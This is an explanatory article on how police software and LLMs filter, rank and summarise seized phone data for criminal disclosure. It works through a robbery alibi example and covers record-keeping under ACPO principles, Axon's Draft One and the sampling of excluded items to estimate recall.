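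For photographs and video, an object detector assigns labels such as "phone" or "bicycle", each with a confidence score, and the search returns images that score above a threshold. People choose both the labels and the threshold. *Scout* (2025), which presents a prototype for sifting seized data with LLMs, proposes training vision models to find images of interest to an investigation. In a robbery those would probably be images of phones and cash, so the search could miss a photograph of the suspect asleep on a sofa, even if it supported an alibi.

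### How software scores relevance

The 80,000 items that survive the filters now receive scores or labels. The main methods differ in what people have to supply.

**A classifier trained on labelled examples.** Officers read a sample of items and mark each one relevant or not relevant. A training program then gives every word a weight, choosing weights that separate the two groups as well as possible. In the simplest version, the score of a new message is

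$$s(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ measures how prominently word $i$ appears in the message, $w_i$ is that word's weight and $b$ is a constant. If the officers marked many messages about phones and shops as relevant, "phone" and "shops" get large positive weights and messages containing them rise up the list.

Fisher points out that this process relies on accurate early decisions by officers. It also relies on officers having seen the right kinds of example. Cormack and Grossman mention a test on news stories in which a classifier failed completely on two topics because the training set contained no relevant examples of them. An officer who labels only incriminating messages as relevant gives the program no example of an alibi. The software Fisher describes can flag items that an officer rejected but that score highly, which helps catch her mistakes. This check does not help with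 items that score low and that she has never opened.

**Continuous active learning.** Here the reviewer's decisions retrain the ranking as the review goes on. The 2015 version works as follows:

1. Somebody supplies one relevant document, or writes an artificial one from a description of the topic.
2. The software adds 100 random documents and temporarily treats them as not relevant.
3. It trains a classifier on this set, removes the random documents and ranks the collection.
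4. A reviewer labels the highest-scoring documents, starting with a single document and taking a slightly larger batch each round.
5. The software adds the reviewer's labels to the training set and returns to step 2, until the reviewer has found enough relevant documents.

In the authors' tests, this generally matched or beat the alternatives for the same reviewing effort, but it can still miss unusual language. Their program ignored any word that occurred only once in the collection, so if "kipping" appeared only once in the phone's data, it would add nothing to the score.

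The artificial starting document offers a simple way to look for evidence that helps the suspect. An officer could pursue the line of inquiry that points away from the suspect by running a second review that starts from "He was at his sister's all evening", but the software won't do this unless someone asks it to.

**Similarity of text embeddings.** An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a piece of text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The software makes an embedding $a$ of the officer's query and an embedding $b$ of each message, then calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

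$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the query is (3, 4) and a message is (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity is 0.96. A message at (4, −3) scores 0.

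This method can match "asleep on her sofa" with "kipping at his sister's", although the phrases share no important words. But the score measures closeness to the officer's query. The cousin's note may well score low against "stolen phone outside the shops" because it is about a man who stayed in, which is also why it is useful to the defence.

To have an LLM label relevance, somebody writes a prompt that describes the case and what counts as relevant. The model then assigns each item a label such as "highly relevant", "relevant", "marginal" or "not relevant". A prompt that asks for "evidence of the robbery" will probably produce different labels from one that adds "or of where any suspect was that evening".

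*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalyses a trial in which the law firm Redgrave tested a generative AI tool on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. When the firm counted marginal items as relevant, along with those the tool had labelled as errors, recall was about 88% and precision about 29%. The recall figure rests on only 73 relevant documents in a sample, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 94%. A ranked list can be cut at any point, but this tool's labels offered only two workable cut-offs, strict and liberal, with no principled way to choose between them. Cormack and Grossman developed continuous active learning, so they have some stake in their conclusion that older methods are as effective and more efficient. They could not compare costs because the tool's supplier declined to say how much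 it charges for extra use.

It is also unclear whether CPS guidance covers LLM labelling. The guidance accepts search tools that use "unambiguous calculations", including predictive coding, which is lawyers' term for trained classifiers. An LLM prompt written in ordinary English is arguably too ambiguous to qualify.

All these methods depend on someone's judgment of what is relevant, and people's judgments differ. In the Redgrave documents, junior lawyers rejected 34% of the items that a senior expert considered relevant. A classifier trained by one of those junior lawyers would reproduce some of that disagreement across the whole collection.

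### Where the list stops

The cut-off in the friend's case is rank 10,000. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (2026) notes that, in practice, available time, reviewers' effort or a fixed budget may determine how many documents people assess. These are legitimate reasons to stop, but they are unrelated to whether any relevant items remain.

*Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (Stevenson and Bin-Hezam, 2023) reviews alternative stopping rules. One simple rule is to stop after 50 irrelevant documents in a row. Another is to stop when new relevant documents suddenly become rarer. Such rules are easy to apply, but the reviewer needs a sample or a statistical model to estimate the recall she has reached.

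Suppose now that the software dated the cousin's note correctly and transcribed every word. The note scores poorly because it mentions neither the phone nor the shops, and it ranks 10,240th. At 500 items a day, the officer would have reached it midway through day 21.

If an LLM then writes a summary, the software may make another selection from the 10,000 items. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds passages that seem to match a request and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Typically it divides the items into short passages, compares their embeddings with that of the request and passes on the closest, perhaps 20. Calder and colleagues list retrieval failure among the reasons that such systems still produce errors. The summary may cite a source for every sentence, which makes its contents easier to check, but it will not cite a passage that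 the model never received.

### Why losses multiply

When one step follows another, each can find only what earlier steps have left. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, illustrate the effect with three stages. If keyword filtering finds 70% of the relevant items, a ranking tool finds 80% and manual review finds 75%, together they find

$$0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.42$$

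or 42%. Out of 100 relevant messages, 70 pass the keyword filter, 56 remain after ranking and the reviewers recognise 42. No single stage missed more than 30%, yet more than half the relevant messages have gone.

The percentages are illustrative, and multiplying them gives the exact overall recall only if each one was measured on the relevant items that reached that stage. If each stage's recall was measured separately on the full collection, overall recall depends on how many of the same messages the stages miss. It could be as high as 70% if the keyword filter also misses every message that the later stages miss, or as low as 25% if no two stages miss the same message.

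In the Redgrave trial, the LLM tool alone found about 88% of the documents the expert considered relevant, and the junior lawyers accepted 66% of them. Multiplying the two rates gives 58%, close to the 59.5% recall that Cormack and Grossman found when they counted only documents that both the tool and the lawyers had accepted. Human review improved precision but lost about a third of the relevant documents.

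An officer should ask which steps a supplier's recall figure covers. The system built by Khatiwala and colleagues uses simple pattern-matching to discard rows before the language model processes any. In their tests, this cut 82,892 rows to 30,418, and they report that they calculated recall only on the rows that remained. For names, addresses and free text, they required the pattern-matching to catch only half of the relevant rows in a test sample. If the model then found 95% of the names in the rows it received, overall recall for names could be as low as about 48%.

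If the force ranks all the extracted items and runs the keyword search separately, the officer will receive any message that either method finds. She will also have more to read, which is presumably why forces filter by keyword first.

### What an officer should be able to answer

Before an officer describes how the police examined the phone, she should be able to answer the questions below or name the person who can. She does not need to be able to calculate a cosine herself.

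| Step | Questions | Signs that somebody has overlooked it |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Which type was it? Which apps could the tool not decode? What did the legal authority exclude? | An app on the phone's home screen is missing from the download |
| Date filter | Which dates and time zone? What happened to undated items? | Items carry impossible dates, or conversations begin halfway through |
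| Keywords | Who chose them? Do any test the suspect's account? How does the tool treat plurals, punctuation and nicknames? | Every term describes the offence, or a common word gets no hits |
| Duplicates | Were the removed items identical or only similar? Where were the copies? | A reply appears without the message it answers |
| Transcription, translation and object detection | Did they run before or after the filters? Which items produced no usable text or labels? | The results contain no voice notes |
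| Scoring | Who labelled the examples or wrote the query or prompt? What did they count as relevant? | Nobody can produce the prompt, or every "relevant" example is incriminating |
| Cut-off | Who set it, and why there? How many items fall below it? | It is the product's default, or relevant items are still appearing on the last page |
| Summary | How many passages did the model receive, and from which items? | The summary does not mention the suspect's account |

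An officer can also detect a missing step by adding up the items, if someone has recorded how many entered and left each stage. In the friend's case the figures balance, because 120,000 items filtered out, 70,000 below the cut-off and 10,000 shown make 200,000. If the extraction report had listed 212,000 items, 12,000 would have been lost between the extraction and the officer's screen, and she would need to find out where before signing anything about what the phone contained.

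## Keeping a record from which the process can be reconstructed

An officer can balance the totals for the friend's phone only if somebody wrote them down at the time. British police had a standard for such records long before they had AI. *ACPO Good Practice Guide for Digital Evidence* (Williams, 2012) restated four principles from the Association of Chief Police Officers' earlier editions. Under principle 3, investigators should record every process they apply to digital evidence in enough detail for an independent third party to repeat the work and reach the same result.

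The principle supports the prosecution's duty to show that the evidence is no more and no less than it was when the police first took it. Where practicable, investigators copy the device, or the relevant part of it, and work in a way that somebody else could repeat from the same copy. Williams allows them to narrow the examination to suit their resources, provided they can justify the decision and record their reasons. An officer may therefore stop at rank 10,000 because she has 20 days, but she has to record both the cutoff and the reason.

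### Whether AI tools can meet the principle

Under Principle 3, the process should be recorded and a second examiner should be able to repeat the result. Any AI tool can supply the record if its developer builds in logging, but repeatability depends on the method.

Date filters and keyword searches return the same results each time, given the same data, settings and software version. A trained classifier will normally give the same message the same score again, but only if the force has kept the trained version, because training a new one from the same collection may not reproduce it. The continuous active learning program that Cormack and Grossman described adds 100 random documents in every round, so to repeat the process a second examiner would need to know which documents it drew, how the reviewer labelled each item and in what order. An LLM can give a different answer even with the same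 files, prompt and settings.

Horsman (2020), in *ACPO principles for digital evidence*, asked whether the principle should change, because the four principles had hardly changed in over ten years. SCL's *Computer forensics and the ACPO guide*, from a British association for technology lawyers, suggests softer wording, under which the third party should "where possible" achieve the same "or comparable" result. Adding "where possible" is sensible, but accepting a "comparable" result would be risky for an LLM's summaries, because two summaries of a phone could count as comparable even if only one mentions the alibi. It seems better to keep the strict test for the steps that can meet it, and to preserve the actual output of those that cannot.

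### Why the same input can give different outputs

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, which the software converts into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly. The software then picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities. Developers include this randomness to avoid repetitive and formulaic text, as the Federation of American Scientists explains.

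Suppose a draft contains 50 points at which the model gives one wording a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The chance that two runs agree at any one point is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The chance that they agree at all 50 is 0.82⁵⁰, or about 1 in 20,000. Most differences would be harmless. But one run might produce a draft in which the suspect "said" he was at his sister's, and the next a draft in which he "claimed" to be there, and a prosecutor may read the two differently.

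Developers can turn off the random choice by having the software always take the highest-scoring token, but small differences can remain. Computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the order of the additions, which may vary with how busy the supplier's machines are. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and all the later text depends on that choice.

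Suppliers also change their products. Draft One, which writes police reports from body-camera audio, used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo when Axon announced it in 2024, according to 404 Media's *Here Is What Axon’s Bodycam Report Writing AI Looks Like*. A supplier can switch models, or rewrite the hidden instructions sent with each request, without changing the product's name. Running an old recording through the current version may therefore not show an expert what the earlier version wrote.

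A search index can change too. In retrieval-augmented generation, the model might receive only the 20 passages closest to the request. If the police add a second phone to the case and five of its passages rank in the top 20, five of the original passages drop out, and the model answers the same question from different evidence.

A force therefore needs to save the outputs as well as the settings, so that it can show the text the officer had in front of her even if nobody can generate it again. Running the tool again can still help a supervisor find sentences to check. If a sentence about a red jacket appears in only four of ten new drafts, the supervisor has good reason to check it against the footage. But the new drafts show how stable the tool is and cannot replace a missing original.

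### What the record must contain

For each search, summary or draft, a second person needs the following:

- the source files, a hash of each one, and the method of extraction
- the product, model and version used at every step, including transcription and translation
- the officer's query or prompt, the supplier's hidden instructions, and any examples that officers labelled
- every filter and threshold, the order in which they ran, who set them and why
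- the score and rank of every item that the software scored, whether or not it appeared on the officer's screen
- the transcripts, ranked lists and first drafts exactly as the software produced them
- what each person opened, tagged, edited or deleted, with names and times

Forces are most likely to lack the scores of excluded items, because developers of a product meant to show results have little reason to make it store the rest. Without those scores, nobody can tell whether a message missed the cut-off narrowly or by 60,000 places.

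Prompts matter because a finished document may not reveal them. Thorne describes a Derbyshire detective who is under criminal investigation for allegedly instructing a chatbot to produce case paperwork in ways intended to influence charging decisions. The detective has not been charged. The instructions would be much better evidence of what happened than the paperwork.

Many products log that someone used them, which is far easier than logging what the product did. Two 2026 decisions by Arizona court commissioner Daniel Fenzel illustrate the difference. According to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, police in Gilbert submitted an arrest narrative with a notice that Draft One had generated it and the officer had reviewed it. Fenzel found probable cause for the misdemeanour allegations but gave the narrative limited weight, because he had little information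 about how much the AI had contributed to it. He rejected a felony allegation for an unrelated reason, the lack of evidence that the alleged victim feared imminent injury.

The other decision concerned a drink-driving arrest and a different product, Truleo. According to the notice on that report, all its facts came from the trooper's own account. But the court papers did not include the account, so Fenzel could not work out which allegations the software had written, and he released the suspect. Gilbert's police department knows of no other commissioner in the county who has made such findings, and two rulings by one person are weak evidence of how courts will respond. Still, his difficulty was real, because both notices showed that an officer had used AI without giving him anything to compare with the final text.

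### What Draft One kept and what it discarded

Draft One works from an automatic transcript of body-camera audio and does not analyse the video. The officer selects recordings, enters the type of incident and receives a draft with bracketed gaps to fill in. After editing the draft, the officer types their name under an acknowledgement and either submits the report or copies the text into another records system.

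EFF (2025) investigated Draft One using Axon's manuals and public records from police agencies. It found that the product saved neither its first draft nor later versions. When an officer pasted the text elsewhere and closed the window, the draft disappeared. The logs recorded little beyond the fact that an officer had requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed the settings. If a report described a threatening gesture, nobody could tell from the record whether the officer had seen it or the model had inferred it from the audio.

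Some police agencies had difficulty even counting the reports they had written with Draft One. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the product's name. Axon, the supplier, had a better record of how the software was used than the police in Frederick, Colorado, did. They were struggling to find their reports when an Axon representative explained that the company tracked them internally, and exported the data.

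An Axon senior product manager gave two reasons for the design at a public discussion. He said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors, and that officers would not have to worry about extra copies. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) similarly says that the text stays in the officer's browser so that no report is stored outside the agency's own records system.

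The concern about extra copies is reasonable, because police reports contain sensitive details about victims and witnesses, and an agency should know where every copy is. But the agency could store the draft in its own system, so this concern does not justify keeping no copy at all. The concern about disclosure is much weaker. A draft causes disclosure problems mainly when it differs from the signed report in some way that matters, and that is when a court most needs it.

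Another Axon employee compared the process to word processing, where nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF replied that a word-processed report has one author, whereas Draft One's text comes first from the company's system and then from the officer, which arguably makes two records. This reply justifies keeping the first draft, but it is less persuasive about the officer's own later edits, because a complete history would expose every false start to cross-examination. An early version of California's SB 524 (California Legislature, 2025) would have required police to keep every draft, but the final law requires only the first.

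EFF points out that an officer whose testimony contradicts the report could blame the AI for the contradictory passage, and that this would be hard to disprove without the AI's draft. The missing draft can therefore protect a dishonest officer. By the same reasoning, an honest officer who overlooked the AI's error would struggle to prove that the AI made it.

### What has changed since 2025

When California's governor signed SB 524, EFF observed that police could comply only if Axon changed Draft One, officers saved drafts themselves, or departments stopped using it. Axon scheduled a feature for December 2025 that retains first drafts. According to Axon's May 2026 guide, administrators can download each draft as a text file, and the audit trail records when somebody downloads or deletes one. Administrators can also run a report of Draft One use across all officers, which addresses part of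 the problem Lafayette had.

The feature has substantial limits. It is off until an agency turns it on, and Axon offers it only to law enforcement in the United States, so a British force could not use it. It saves the draft as the officer first sees it but none of the edited versions. An agency can also choose to delete drafts along with the underlying recordings, so a draft may be deleted while the report based on it is still in use. Axon advises against this setting for agencies that must keep reports longer than recordings.

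A more serious gap is that Draft One does not keep the notes officers give it. Officers can type or dictate notes before the software writes anything, and it works those notes into the draft, but it logs only that they were supplied. If the saved draft of the robbery report put the suspect in a red jacket and nobody mentioned a jacket on the recording, the draft would not show whether the officer supplied that detail or the model made it up. Fenzel had a similar problem with the Truleo report because the trooper's original account was missing.

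The audit entries that Axon lists include the officer's name and IP address, the recordings used, the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest. These entries can help a supervisor spot some kinds of misuse, such as when an agency has blocked Draft One for felonies and an officer who was blocked changed the charge level and tried again. But the listed entries do not include the model's version or its instructions. The signature entry is also less informative than it looks, because an officer can copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before the software asks for a signature.

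### A log entry for one excluded message

A selection tool needs a more detailed log than a report writer does, because nobody will see most of the items it handles. The table gives an invented log entry for the cousin's voice note on the friend's phone. The software transcribed the note correctly and ranked it 10,240th.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Search 7, 2 April 2026, 09:12 UTC, started by DC Shah |
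| Item | Exhibit KP/3, item 118,342 of 200,000; voice note, 6 seconds |
| Hash of audio file | SHA-256, beginning 9f2c71 (full value in the file list) |
| Sent | 12 March 2026, 20:50 UTC, from a contact saved as "Cuz" |
| Date filter | 9 to 15 March 2026: passed |
| Keyword filter | 34 terms, list 3: passed on "Deano" |
| Duplicates | None found |
| Transcript | "Deano's kipping at his sister's. He's not coming out." Speech model 4.1, unedited |
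| Query | "stolen phone outside the shops", written by DC Shah |
| Ranking | Embedding model 2.3; similarity 0.312; rank 10,240 of 80,000 |
| Cut-off | Rank 10,000 (similarity 0.315), set by DS Cole; reason: 20 days' reading time |
| Result | Not shown |
| Opened by | Nobody, as of 30 April 2026 |

Anyone who reads this entry can see that the note ranked 240 places below the cut-off, with a similarity score 0.003 lower than that of the last item the officer saw, and that the cut-off was based on the time available. The query was about the stolen phone, not where the suspect was. A supervisor could ask for another half-day's reading or a second search for messages about the suspect's whereabouts.

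She would first have to find the entry, and nothing in it marks the note as important. The log is mainly useful later, when the suspect tells his lawyer that his cousin sent a message that night. The police can then use it to find the note and explain in a few minutes why the officer never saw it. If they had only a list of the 10,000 items the software displayed, they could say that the note was not on the list, but not whether the extraction missed it, a filter removed it or the ranking placed it too low.

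The 120,000 items that the filters removed can have shorter entries because the software never scored them. Each entry needs only an item number, a hash, the filter that removed the item and the value that failed. If the software had wrongly dated the note to 1995, its entry would show that date beside the words "date filter", and an officer could find it by searching the log for dates before the phone was made.

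### Handing the record to a second officer

A force can find out whether its records are good enough by giving one to an officer who had no part in the investigation. She gets the record and nothing else. She may not speak to the first officer, telephone the supplier or run the tool again. She then answers four questions:

1. What did the first officer search, and with what words?
2. What did the filters remove, and in what order?
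3. How did the software rank the rest, and where did the list stop?
4. What did people change after the software had finished?

Somebody should also choose ten excluded items at random and ask her at which step each one was excluded. This guards against relying on a covering note that describes only what the process was supposed to do. If the note mentions a date filter for the week of the robbery but three of the ten items have no date, she will need the record to show what the filter did with undated items.

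For the friend's phone, she should be able to report how many items entered and left each step, and that the whole ranking depended on one query. She may also notice that nobody ran a search for the suspect's account, but a record that reveals such a flaw can still pass.

A Draft One report is harder to reconstruct. If the agency has left draft retention off, the second officer can name the author and the recordings, but she cannot say what the author changed. With retention on, she can compare the first draft with the signed report and mark every difference, but she still cannot separate the author's typed notes from the model's contributions or identify the version of the model. On this evidence, an agency using Draft One can prove only part of how a report was written. Eric Atstupenas, the police lawyer whom Police1 reported on, told chiefs to be ready to answer whether their agency can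 prove this.

The test is less strict than principle 3 because the second officer does not have to produce the same result, so it also suits LLMs. Some steps, such as filters and keyword searches, do repeat exactly, and the force can still apply the full principle to these by having her run them again. The test would not reveal whether somebody had altered the log. The people whose work the log describes should therefore be unable to edit it, and a daily hash of the log, stored elsewhere, would expose later changes.

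### What a full record costs

Storage is the most obvious cost and, for text, probably the smallest. The longest drafts that Draft One offers are about 800 words, or roughly 5 kilobytes. First drafts of all 3,000 Palm Beach reports would take up about 15 megabytes, roughly as much as a minute of body-camera video. If each item on the friend's phone has a one-kilobyte log entry, the whole log is 200 megabytes. Fifty searches of the 80,000 ranked items would add 4 million scores, or another 80 megabytes at 20 bytes each. Video, full phone copies and old software take up much more space, but the police have to keep much of the video and phone data anyway. The Federation of American Scientists lists storage, IT support and training among the costs of AI report writing that still need study, and IT support and training may well be more expensive than storage.

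Privacy is a harder problem because the friend's phone contains messages from his doctor, his employer and dozens of people with no connection to the robbery. A log that quotes every message copies all of this into a system that more people may be able to open. The specimen entry includes the transcript for ease of reading, but a working log could hold only the item number and hash. The transcript would then stay with the exhibit, under the same access rules as the phone. Prompts need the same care, since an officer may paste a victim's whole statement into one. The supplier's use of the material is also a concern. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) records an amendment that would restrict suppliers to using police data for its intended law enforcement purpose.

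Suppliers may object that their hidden instructions and scoring methods are trade secrets. A force can deal with some of this in the purchase contract, while it still has bargaining power. The contract could require the supplier to log a version number and a hash of its instructions with every output, and to keep the instructions themselves in case a court orders their release. The hash would reveal nothing useful to a competitor, but it would later show whether the instructions the supplier released were the ones it had used. The supplier has a poor claim to withhold the scores given to material on a suspect's phone, because they describe the evidence in the case and the force is paying for the search. How much of the log the defence may see is a separate legal question.

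A complete log can still be useless to the person who needs it. EFF found that in 2025 an auditor who wanted to know how one department used Draft One might have had to open hundreds of officers' logs one at a time. Nobody will read 200,000 entries about a phone either. A usable record starts with a page that lists the totals for each step, the queries, the cut-offs and the names of the people who set them. The detailed entries follow, and an officer can search them by item, date or reason for removal. Software can produce the front page by counting the log entries, but an LLM asked to summarise the log might leave something out.

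## Testing what the software left out

A complete log would let the police explain why nobody saw the cousin's voice note, but only after somebody had told them to look for it. An officer has to open some of the items the software excluded to find out earlier whether any are relevant. Such checks will matter more in England and Wales, where the government plans to tell officers that they need not read everything they hold.

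### The Fisher review and the government's response

The plan comes from the barrister Jonathan Fisher KC's review of disclosure, which the Home Office published in March 2025. The largest case on the Serious Fraud Office's system then held 48 million documents. An officer who read 500 a day, 220 days a year, would need more than 400 years to finish. Fisher called it "inconceivable" that officers could accurately review and list so much by hand, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office proposes AI tooling to accelerate digital disclosure*. In the review, he also rejected giving the defence the "keys to the warehouse", meaning full access to unfiltered material. Police and prosecutors would therefore remain responsible for finding what might help the accused.

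In July 2026, the government responded to Fisher's 45 recommendations and to ten more on disclosure from Sir Brian Leveson's review of the criminal courts. The table lists the proposals that concern software and the Home Office's published answers.

| Proposal | Government's answer | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| The disclosure code should say that officers may use technology to find relevant and disclosable material, with no duty to review every item by hand | Accepted | A new version of the code |
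| A working group on disclosure technology, including measures of accuracy | Accepted with changes: one forum with two groups, one of which includes defence and judicial representatives | Terms of reference |
| A cross-agency protocol on AI | Accepted | The protocol, covering human oversight, testing and records |
| Technology to prepare schedules, and AI summaries of the items listed | Accepted with changes | Pilots, and checks under working conditions |
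| Schedules built from metadata, such as dates and senders | Accepted | A new version of the code, and guidance |
| In the most complex cases, full details for the court of how the prosecution configured its tools | Agreed to explore a pilot | A pilot |
| In Crown Court cases, a document telling the defence which technology the prosecution used and how it checked the quality | Accepted in principle | Decisions on content, and possibly new court rules |
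| Certification by an officer that the tools were correctly configured and competently operated | Declined in favour of organisation-wide assurance | Nothing for the individual officer |
| Defence search terms for unused material, with the results going to the defence | Accepted in principle | Court rules or practice directions |

The government also declined Fisher's proposal to let the prosecution hand back copies of material that a defendant had once held, which might have helped him find his own alibi. It objected that this would usually mean extracting and reviewing a whole device, when the law requires the police to extract only what they need.

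The Home Office press release that accompanied the response, *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, describes the government as "legislating" to allow AI in evidence review. In the response itself, the government promises to change the code issued under the 1996 Act but gives no date. According to *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm* (2026), an analysis by the defence-side law firm Peters & Peters, the code has so far not addressed whether technology can replace a person reading line by line. Officers are signing certificates under the old code until the new version takes effect.

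PoliceAI, the national centre for AI in policing, will pilot tools that automatically summarise digital material, and the Home Office hopes to extend them to all forces in 2027. It says officers currently write a summary of every potentially relevant file. Peters & Peters expects lawyers to encounter the new tools in live cases before the government has finished the code and guidance. That timetable may be optimistic. Thorne reports that forces have since been told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements.

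The Home Office promises that the protocol will make AI use "auditable, evidence based and capable of effective scrutiny". It calls technology an aid to "thinking" disclosure, not a substitute for legal duties or professional judgment. But Peters & Peters sees the protocol as the first official approval for the prosecution to identify relevant and disclosable material without any human review. Both descriptions can be right, because people may supervise a process closely even if nobody opens a particular message.

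The government refused individual certification because the agencies that would have to provide it raised concerns. The refusal is partly reasonable, since a detective is badly placed to vouch for how a supplier configured its product. But force-wide assurance can establish only that a tool generally works, so somebody has to test in the case itself whether a query about a stolen phone was a good way to search the friend's messages.

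### Estimating how much is missing

The test combines recall with the elusion rate, which is the share of items set aside as irrelevant that are in fact relevant. If $F$ is the number of relevant items found, $M$ the number missed and $U$ the number of items set aside, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{F}{F+M} \qquad\qquad \text{elusion rate} = \frac{M}{U}$$

The officer knows $F$ and $U$ but not $M$, so she estimates $M$ from a random sample of the unseen items.

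On the friend's phone, she has read 10,000 of the 200,000 items. Suppose she marked 4,000 as relevant. A colleague then tests the other 190,000 as follows:

1. He lists every unseen item from the log, whichever step removed it.
2. He uses a random number generator to pick 1,500, and records how he did so.
3. He mixes in some items that the officer has already read, so that whoever judges the sample can't tell which ones the software rejected.
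4. A reader opens each original item, plays the voice notes and marks what is relevant.
5. He removes the mixed-in items and counts the relevant ones that remain.

At 500 items a day, this takes a little over three days. Suppose the reader finds 3 relevant items among the 1,500. The estimated elusion rate is 3/1,500, or 0.2%, which suggests that the search missed 0.002 × 190,000 = 380 relevant items. Estimated recall is

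$$\frac{4{,}000}{4{,}000+380} \approx 91\%$$

Three is a small count, and another sample might easily have contained one or six relevant items, so the colleague calculates a 95% interval for the elusion rate. The lower end, about 0.04%, is the rate at which a sample would contain three or more relevant items only 2.5% of the time. The upper end, about 0.58%, is the rate at which a sample would contain three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. At these rates, the 190,000 items would include between roughly 80 and 1,110 missed items, and recall would be between 98% and 78%.

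A larger sample narrows the range, though slowly. If the colleague sampled 6,000 items and found 12 relevant ones, the estimate would still be 380, but the interval would run from about 200 to 660, and recall would range from 95% to 86%. Reviewing the sample would take 12 working days.

Relevant items could remain even if the sample contained none. If the true elusion rate were $p$, the chance of drawing 1,500 irrelevant items in a row would be about $(1-p)^{1500}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is 0.2%. At that rate, the software would have missed about 380 relevant items. An officer who writes "we checked 1,500 of the remaining items and found nothing" should add that figure.

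She should also avoid quoting the elusion rate alone, because 0.2% sounds negligible even if the search missed most of the relevant items. If she had found only 95 relevant items instead of 4,000, the same 380 missed items would mean recall of 20%, as low as in Blair and Maron's experiment. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (Roitblat, 2022) reports that the lawyers in that experiment had stated in writing that they were satisfied.

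### How the figure goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to sample only the items below the ranking cut-off. Review software keeps a list of these 70,000 items, while the 120,000 that the filters removed may be in another system or have no list at all. Suppose 40 of the 380 missed items are below the cut-off and the filters removed the other 340. A sample of 1,500 from the 70,000 will probably contain one relevant item or none. If it contains one, the colleague will estimate that the search missed about 47 items and that recall is 99%. His arithmetic would be correct for the ranking, but it would leave out the 340 items that the filters removed. A sample of the extracted items also cannot measure what the extraction failed to copy.

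The next mistake is to have the same tool judge the sample. It has already scored these items as irrelevant, so rerunning it will mostly produce the same scores and an elusion rate near zero. A different model is better but may share the first one's weaknesses, such as trouble with slang or poor audio. A person should review the sample using the original items, not the software's transcripts.

People also disagree about which items are relevant. Each relevant item in the sample represents about 127 unseen ones, so changing the decision on one message moves the estimate from 380 to about 250 or 510. It is worth having a second person check every sampled item the first was unsure about.

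The hardest mistake to notice is stopping when the figure looks good. An officer takes a sample, dislikes the result, reads a few hundred more items and samples again, until a sample comes out well. If a poor search has a one in five chance of passing each time, it has about a two in three chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts.

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, show that the same bias affects a widely used stopping rule. Reviewers label a random sample in advance, then work through the ranked collection and stop the first time their estimated recall reaches the target. In a simplified version of their proof, every document in a very large collection is relevant and the target is 50%. If the sample has ten documents, the reviewers stop when they reach the fifth. On average they will have found only

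$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{10}{11} \approx 45\%$$

of the collection. They fall short because they stop at the first moment when the sample makes progress look sufficient, and sometimes it looks sufficient too early.

A force can avoid this by fixing a stopping rule in advance, with a guarantee that accounts for how officers decide when to stop. For example, officers could set aside a random sample that contains ten relevant items, then read down the ranking until they have reached all ten. The chance that they reach all ten before finding 70% of all relevant items is below $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. On the friend's phone, where roughly 2.2% of items are relevant, they would need a random sample of about 460 items to get ten relevant ones.

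This rule is safe but wasteful, because officers will on average read until they reach 91% recall. With more relevant items in the sample, they could stop closer to the target with the same confidence. Lewis and colleagues found that spending more on sampling reduces the total cost of a review in almost all scenarios. Their rules also work with any ranking software, so police forces can use them even if they cannot change how a commercial product chooses the next document. However, the rules depend on the sample being labelled correctly.

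### Looking for the defence case

Even a perfectly conducted sample is a poor way to find one particular message. The chance that a random 1,500 of 190,000 items includes the cousin's voice note is about 0.8%. For a 50% chance, the colleague would have to sample 95,000 items, which would take 190 working days.

Overall recall is not much more informative about the alibi. Suppose the friend's phone holds ten messages about where the suspect was that evening, and the officer's search for the stolen phone found one of them. Recall for the alibi is then 10%, while recall for the whole phone stays at about 91%. The other nine messages are a small part of the 380 missed items, and the sample has about a 7% chance of containing any of them.

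So the officer also needs to run searches based on what the defence might say, across all 200,000 items, including those the filters removed. In the robbery case, she could search for the sister's name, "Deano" and words for sleeping, and rerun the ranking with the suspect's account as the query.

She could also run a simpler check by opening every item that the friend sent or received between eight and ten that night, regardless of its score, since the robbery took place shortly after nine. If there are 300 items, this takes a little more than half a day. The cousin's voice note is among them. She would have to check undated items and items with impossible dates separately, in case the software had misread the time.

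These searches depend on someone thinking of the right defence. An alibi is an obvious one, but a suspect might instead say he bought the phone in a pub, or that the friend had borrowed his jacket. His lawyers may explain this in a defence statement, which sets out the issues in dispute. Prosecutors must keep disclosure under review as a case develops, so this statement should lead to new searches of the whole collection.

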